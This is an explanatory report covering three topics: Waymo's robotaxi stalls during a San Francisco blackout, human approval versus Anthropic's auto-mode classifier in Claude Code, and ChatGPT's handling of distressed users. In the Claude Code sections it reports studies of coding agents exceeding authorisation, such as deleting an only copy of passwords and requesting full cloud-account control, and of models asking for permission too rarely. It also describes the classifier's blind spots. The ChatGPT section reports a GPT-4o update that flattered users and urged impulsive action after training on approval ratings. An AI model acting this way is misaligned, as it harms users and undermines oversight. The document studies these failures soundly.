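| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down | Waymo |
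| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue. Ten minutes later, one is still on hold | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

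Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the software could handle them. Waymo says the cars sent its remote team more requests than the staff could answer promptly. Outside experts had first suspected that the blackout cut the cars' mobile connection to that team.

Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. The company says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first few hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, recalled problems with the cars almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The blocked road at the substation supports her account, though only one car blocked it, and that car may have stopped for some other reason.

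### How many cars stalled

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That is more than Waymo's entire local fleet, which Axios puts at about 1,000 cars. Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

The authority's figure is probably a count of events. Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events", which California defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. That is an average of almost two for each car that entered the area. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or erratic drivers, and that it cannot always tell afterwards whether a car really needed the help.

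Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, the largest number consistent with Waymo's percentage. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The 96% would include a car that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove off, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The length and location of each stop would measure the harm better, but Waymo has not released either to the city. At first it claimed even the number of stops was confidential.

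San Francisco's records contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also concedes that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

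### Why the requests piled up

A fallback that suits single failures can break down when every car needs it. As an invented example, suppose 500 cars are driving through a blackout, and each sends a request for help after 3 minutes of driving. Fifty remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 100 requests a minute.

At first, the 500 cars send about 167 requests a minute and a queue forms. Cars that are stationary, either waiting for a worker or getting help, send no new requests, so the rate falls as the queue grows. If *x* cars are stationary, the other 500 − *x* send (500 − *x*)/3 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when this rate equals the 100 requests a minute that the workers can handle, which happens at *x* = 200. Each of the 200 cars then stands still for about 200/100 = 2 minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event in California.

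The next table changes one number at a time and assumes that requests arrive evenly. Unless a row specifies otherwise, there are 500 cars and 50 workers.

| Situation | Cars stationary | Time each car stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, a request every 30 minutes | about 8 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout, a request every 3 minutes | 200 | 2 minutes |
| The same blackout with 1,000 cars | 700 | 7 minutes |
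| The same blackout with 350 cars | 50 | 30 seconds |
| The same blackout with 72 workers | about 71 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout, a request every 6 minutes | about 38 | 30 seconds |

In the blackout, the company's 50 workers can keep only 300 of its 500 cars moving, although nine workers could run this service on an ordinary day. If the company doubles its fleet without hiring, all the extra cars end up stationary. If it instead sends 150 of the original 500 cars home, 300 still keep moving and no car waits in the queue.

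The problem can be worse on real streets than in the example, because a stopped car can block the cars behind it, which may then need help too. Smith saw in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a remote worker helps the second car in a line, it still can't move until someone helps the first. Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry. Before Waymo published its explanation, he suggested that a poor system could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would.

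Companies normally rely on their cars needing help at different times. If each of 500 cars independently had a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, about five would need it at once, and more than 15 almost never would. A blackout removes this protection because it gives every car in the area the same problem at once.

### Whether the failure was one of management

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless-vehicle safety, told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble.

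The queue example supports him on timing, because withdrawing some cars early can clear the queue without reducing the number that are moving, while cars that have already stalled are much harder to withdraw. Waymo had a warning by about 3 pm, when its own buildings lost power, but an hour later its press office was still telling the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the service was running, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

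Waymo explained at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026 why it had waited to suspend service. It said that its procedure was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips already under way, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Suspending service would also have left passengers with fewer ways to travel, because the blackout had disrupted trains and trams. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips and let current ones finish, which would have reduced the number of cars on the road without stranding passengers.

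I would be wrong to absolve the software entirely, though.

 Engineers had decided how often a car asked for confirmation and where it waited for the reply, and Waymo's first remedies changed the software.

### What the software changes can fix

Waymo told the CPUC in January that staff can now mark an area as having a blackout. This gives the cars the reason the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests about them. A car that detects one dark signal can't tell whether the cause is a blackout, a local fault or an error by its own cameras, but dark signals across a whole district almost certainly mean a power cut. Staff also get an automatic alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner.

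These changes correspond to the last row of the queue example, where cars send requests half as often and the queue disappears. They also remove some of the human checks that Waymo had considered prudent. The company has not published how often remote workers told cars not to cross, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the checks gave.

The changes are also specific to blackouts. After an earthquake, cars might encounter rubble, burst water mains and crowds in the road, and would need remote help for new reasons. If the mobile network also failed, they could not receive the blackout marking or contact a remote worker. They would then have to find somewhere to stop without help, which is why Smith wants a minimum standard for these stops.

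### Staffing and emergency plans

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report of the March hearing. Insurance Journal reports a fleet of more than 2,500 cars, so each assistant would cover about 36 cars if all of them were on duty at once. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its own ratio or say when it would have enough capacity for faster responses.

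Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times on 20 December and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The line had already failed in June 2025, when five calls during another emergency brought no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

"Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Waymo's Sam Cooper told the supervisors, as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company has since trained more of its hotline staff, begun sorting problems by urgency and promised an open line to the city during large events. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to call in many more workers in an emergency. Those workers would be idle on most days, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for them. Making the existing staff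 work faster is a poor substitute, because people who approve requests all day may stop examining them.

Extra staff would also need a plan that the city knows about. In a paper two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley recommended that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. SFMTA asked the state for similar measures: emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, consultation with local agencies, and joint exercises to test the plans. It also wants data on where and how long cars stop, because planners need to know the pattern to prepare for it.

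On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock when more than 100,000 people travelled to see San Francisco's fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards for major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He cited reports that the controls that let emergency workers move a car by hand had not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. The traffic signals had power that night, so the blackout software was not tested, but the gridlock suggests that crowds and blocked roads remain a problem.

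### Who can order the cars off the road

San Francisco could not order Waymo to suspend service, because California regulates driverless cars at the state level. The mayor instead texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, beginning with the location of the blocked fire crew. Waymo suspended service minutes later, but the messages suggest that he did not learn of the suspension until 8:24 pm. A city with a less prominent mayor, or one dealing with a less responsive chief executive, might have had no effective way to reach the company.

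The state has since given local officials a formal one. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026)

 sets out the rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April:

- Companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
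- Remote workers must meet standards for training and qualifications.
- The department can limit a company's fleet size, or where and when its cars drive, if public safety requires it.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

These rules address the unanswered telephone and the lack of local authority. They do less about cars that have already stalled. A company can send an order to leave within two minutes, but a car that is boxed in or waiting for help cannot leave. The power to limit fleet size could prevent this, provided the department uses it before an emergency. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, want to go further by requiring companies to meet extra permit conditions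 once their fleets pass a certain size.

In August 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). According to the approval letter (CPUC, 2026), Waymo had supplied more information, at the staff's request, about keeping passengers safe during disruptions. But the worst reported delays on 20 December affected people waiting for an ambulance or a fire engine, not passengers.

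Waymo's reported crash record is a serious argument for expansion. The company told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. If that figure is right, holding back the fleet would also lead to deaths. But the figure covers only crashes, so it leaves out harm from blocked emergency vehicles, and it cannot be used to predict what a larger fleet would do in a disaster that has not yet happened.

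The commission's next set of rules may not address that risk. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, changes to operating areas, airports and specially built vehicles. It has no section on emergency planning, which San Francisco had asked the commission to take up early. The commissioners can vote on the proposal from 8 October 2026.

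## What human approval catches in Claude Code

Waymo had too few people to answer its cars' requests for help. A programming agent on a developer's own computer nearly always has someone to ask, but that person may stop reading the questions.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands as it writes software. It used to ask the user for approval before each of these steps by default, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. In August 2026, the company began replacing these prompts with automated review. It had tested human approval and automated review on the same dangerous commands, and people stopped fewer than one in seven of them.

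### How users answered the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The company reported 93% in March. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a prompt. For example, a developer may reject a harmless plan because it puts a feature in the wrong place. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a danger in one.

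Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a burden. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer that can do almost anything the user can, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any program. About 62% of users had either turned off all prompts at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt off. Without automated review, then, many people would in practice have had no review at all.

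Other agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so reading it carefully might not have helped.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine requests less closely as they accumulate. Automation bias, the tendency to trust the agent too much, can affect even the first request. Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but it does little for someone who trusted the agent from the start.

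*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared software. As reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. They might have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually sound. But they were also looking less closely, which would make them slower to notice if the code got worse.

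Developers mention factors besides tiredness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how much time they had, and what could go wrong.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the research company recorded the answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

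The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
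| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the person could stop a command, together they would stop 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the share by only 0.6 percentage points and requires them to answer every prompt.

If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it allowed, but they rejected six. The commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

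Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had kept to the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. They may have missed the rest because they trusted Claude Code, didn't understand the commands, or didn't care much about code that wasn't theirs.

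### How far to trust the study

Anthropic designed the test and sells the feature that performed best in it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake could not destroy a week of their work or their employer's database. That probably made them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful, although nobody had told them which behaviour mattered.

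Each session contained one planted command, so each tester supplied only one answer. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore compares different testers rather than tracking the same people as they tire. People who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner, so some of the decline may reflect who was still being tested by then.

The planted commands may also have inflated the classifier's score. The classifier checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a dangerous command inserted from outside probably won't fit. But a real agent that goes too far usually takes a step that looks like part of the job. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, or how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The second number matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

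These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but only very large errors could reverse a gap of 75 points. The study is good evidence that a prompt before each command is a poor safeguard for the average user. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who reads every prompt on a system they know well.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. According to a model that graded them, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

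### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, so that the classifier reviews only those that could do real damage:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit any program.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead. Programmers normally keep a project under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can inspect these changes later and undo them.
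3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to websites.

The classifier reviews an action in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags the action, a slower stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that a mistaken agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve its actions.

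More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, turning off security logs, or changing shared systems without review. Some denials are absolute. For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other absolute rules.

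When an action is blocked, Claude Code receives the reason and either tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops. The user remains a fallback but should have to answer a few questions per session instead of hundreds.

In one example Anthropic gives from its own staff, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The classifier flagged the role as going far beyond the request.

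### The error rates from March

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code inside the company. It blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40, which Anthropic counts as false positives. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through.

That percentage is nine of the 52 cases. With so few, the standard 95% interval for the classifier's true miss rate on such actions runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out some of the most worrying cases, harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only actions that an employee rejected or that somebody flagged afterwards.

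Anthropic could have had fewer misses by using the fast filter alone, which missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure), adding the second stage would avoid about 810 false positives and let about one more dangerous action through. A false positive usually leads to one retry, so the second stage is worthwhile if a missed action does less damage than about 800 retries. That seems true of a mess in a test folder but not of damage to a customer database.

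A low false positive rate per action can still produce many interruptions. The payroll company Gusto reports that the classifier denied something in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁶) of at least one false positive. False positives alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

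Anthropic said in March that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The study of testers suggests that the second group is small.

### Actions beyond what the user authorised

Much of the danger in these tests comes from an agent that is trying to help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder that holds rubbish, project files and an old backup. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In the paper's test, Claude Code completed the task by deleting everything without the user's authorisation, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

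They ran about 7,500 trials of harmless tasks across four programming agents, with the permission checks switched off, so the results measure how often agents try to go beyond their instructions, not how often a safeguard stops them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that tends to stop and ask before continuing. The model was the same, so the software around it must have caused most of the difference. The frequent stops don't seem to have prevented much useful work. Across the three models that both agents ran, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

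The true rates may be lower, because a person who rechecked 50 runs agreed with only about three quarters of the violations that the automatic scoring had found. The scenarios also deliberately included temptations, so there is no reason to expect a rate of 27.7% in everyday use.

Telling the agent exactly what it may do helps in some cases. On 76 paired scenarios, removing an explicit statement of the user's consent raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect was much weaker in the larger, more varied set. For GLM-4.6, it shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

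Users also cannot rely on the agent to ask when it should. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask for permission less often while working than they should by their own judgment of the same kind of action.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but an uncertain scope, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer where other people had similar jobs. Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of which would have affected something the user had not authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of these 142 and missed 115 (81.0%).

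Part of the reason is that 51 of the unsafe actions were file changes inside the project, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The classifier allowed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did review and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. A stricter classifier would have blocked more safe actions.

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions reviewed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands, clearly dangerous | 1,053 | 11.0% |
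| Real actions beyond the request | 52 | 17% |
| Actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 91 | 70.3% |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be as hard as possible in this respect, while Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work. They also used only one model and made-up tasks, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. Within these limits, the three tests suggest that the classifier does well when a command is plainly destructive and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant.

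None of these tests measured how well people would have done on the ambiguous requests. People might well have done better, because the person who typed "my stale job" knows which job they meant.

### Fewer questions

If reviewers' attention runs out, an agent that asks them about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling reviewers who tire, but it did not test people.

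At the rates in Anthropic's study, a reviewer stops a dangerous action 17% of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that. An agent might take 200 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If it asks for approval every time, the chance of stopping the dangerous action is (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

Suppose instead that a filter picks the 50 riskiest actions and has a 90% chance of including the dangerous one. The reviewer's chance of stopping it is then 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. That is almost double the chance without the filter, with a quarter as many questions to answer. The filter would be an improvement as long as it included the dangerous action more than 47% of the time. But 15% is still poor, so reducing the number of questions is not enough on its own.

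*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no benefit from asking people fewer questions in a short session. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant tried 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

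| Design | Average number of questions | Unauthorised actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model asks only about some | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Users set their own rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Chance could explain the difference between the first two results. Eighteen questions in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The third result is more surprising. Users could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions. Yan concludes that "ask" is not neutral, because it postpones a decision that people then tend to make in the agent's favour. No task required private information, so users could have chosen "never" for it without losing anything, but only ten of 35 did.

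### Questions about plans

Asking users to approve a whole plan means they get fewer questions, with more context for each. A developer may not know whether one deletion command is correct, but can easily see that a plan to "remove all old branches, including those on the shared server" goes too far. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents confirm the goal and its limits before starting, instead of mostly asking about single actions along the way, as they do now.

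Many developers say they would prefer an agent that checks in at selected points. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users in *Hedwig*. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Hedwig* also cites an earlier study of 48 people, in which 81% preferred confirmation at points during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

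Users' preferences are weaker evidence than their success at catching dangerous steps, and Anthropic's 39% rejection rate only shows that people send plans back. Nobody has yet hidden a dangerous step in 1,000 plans and counted how many users found it. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so something still has to check its actions after approval.

Shukla and colleagues built an agent that learns when to ask for approval from each developer's earlier answers. After several approvals in one part of a project, it asks less often there. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to assume that repeated approval expresses a considered preference, because it may come from fatigue. An agent that learned from a tired developer's approvals would therefore learn to stop asking, even though the developer had not considered the requests carefully.

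### Reversible actions and visible consequences

A user who can undo an action doesn't have to judge it perfectly beforehand. Auto mode already relies on this when it lets Claude Code edit project files freely. Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel a reversible action. An agent could also save a copy of the user's files before each risky step, and ask only about actions that restoring a copy can't undo, such as sending an email.

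For the actions that still need approval, the prompt should describe the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a command that normally deletes temporary files. In the example, it deletes those files in one project but the source code in another, because a separate file determines what the command does. A prompt that shows only the command would look the same in both projects.

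Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment after saving its state. It then gives a list of the changes to a language model, which checks whether they fit the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if they fit, and otherwise restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. The isolated environment has no outside connection, because nobody can take back data that has already left.

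Of 682 tasks designed to lead agents into harm, 6.7% ended harmfully with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with other companies' models, so the result does not describe the product Anthropic sells. The researchers were also testing their own system, and they ran each task only once. Still, showing a reviewer what a command did, such as "deletes 212 source files" instead of "make clean", should help a person as much as a model.

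### When approval reassures without protecting

An approval prompt can do harm even if it stops a few bad actions, because people may take more risks once they believe somebody is checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to supervise the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, so the policies give a false sense of security, make flawed algorithms look legitimate, and let agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

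Part of the argument about welfare offices also applies to developer tools, even though a developer who approves a bad command often suffers the damage personally. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three designs, including the one that stopped the fewest unauthorised actions. A company could also blame a user for a deleted database because the user approved the prompt, even though the company's own research shows that most users would have approved it. The EU's legal duty of human oversight has the same problem.

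Green's criticism also applies to automated review. Users who hear that auto mode outperformed people may hand it work they would never have left unattended. The best protection is to keep measuring how well review works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person responsible for it notices them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A company could do this with its own engineers to learn whether their approvals catch errors.

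### What remains for the user to decide

In most of the classifier's misses in March, it identified the action as dangerous but accepted a vague remark as permission. A user had said "clean up the PR", for instance, and the agent took this to include overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

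A better model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, because it could often infer from context what a person wants, but it could not eliminate them. When someone asks an agent to delete "the old branches", they might mean the copies on their own machine or the ones their colleagues use. Only the user knows which they meant, and sometimes they haven't thought about it until the agent asks.

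Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it has shown how little people catch. The advice makes more sense if such reviews are rare, the reviewer knows the system, and the request describes the consequences. An organisation can also give the review to someone who doesn't gain from a quick approval, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends. The user or the organisation still has to decide which changes count as high-stakes, and auto mode can only follow the rules they give it.

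More people will soon face that decision. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans. Anthropic's published comparison of auto mode with manual approval covers only Claude Code, where users can usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas an email sent by an assistant can't be reversed in this way.

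## ChatGPT and users in distress

Claude Code's approval prompts depend on the user's ability to judge a request. Some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, are suicidal, losing touch with reality, or turning to it in place of other people. They may be least able to judge its answers when a bad answer would do them the most harm.

A dangerous answer about weapons is harmful on its own, but the harm in a conversation about distress can depend on earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of trouble, and that replies that look harmless individually can do harm together. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the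 clock. Answering with friendly curiosity breaks no rule about dangerous content, but it may strengthen the belief.

### The update that agreed too much

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

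OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The company has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A man convinced his colleagues are plotting against him may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees and a thumbs-down to one that asks for evidence.

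The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured the same approval that the model had learned to win. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over it even when users like the model.

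### Why long conversations are harder

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its training many messages later. The classifiers that should block such answers had also missed some, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

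Small risks also add up over a long conversation, as they do over repeated attacks. If each reply independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 500 replies would have about a 39% chance of including at least one harmful one, even if the safeguards never weakened.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column applies those October 2025 rates to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

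| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group this large includes many people in crisis.

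Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others adds about 1,000 false cases, which raises the estimate by two thirds. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing for rare diseases and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

### Use and emotional dependence

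Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier or more dependent on it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), they asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use, and emotional dependence, which includes feeling distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

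People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But the researchers did not randomise time spent, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. They also did not include a group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, which the team says could reflect holidays or the season.

In the randomised comparisons, people with either voice reported less dependence than people who typed for the same amount of time each day, although these advantages shrank among heavy users. A more human-like design therefore did not automatically make people more dependent. However, people with the engaging voice chose to talk for about 40% longer each day than those who typed. A design can appear to reduce dependence at a given level of use and still lead people to use the chatbot more.

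The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who confide in it for hours. In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. If harm is concentrated in the same way, an average over all users could hide most of it.

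### Retraining the answers

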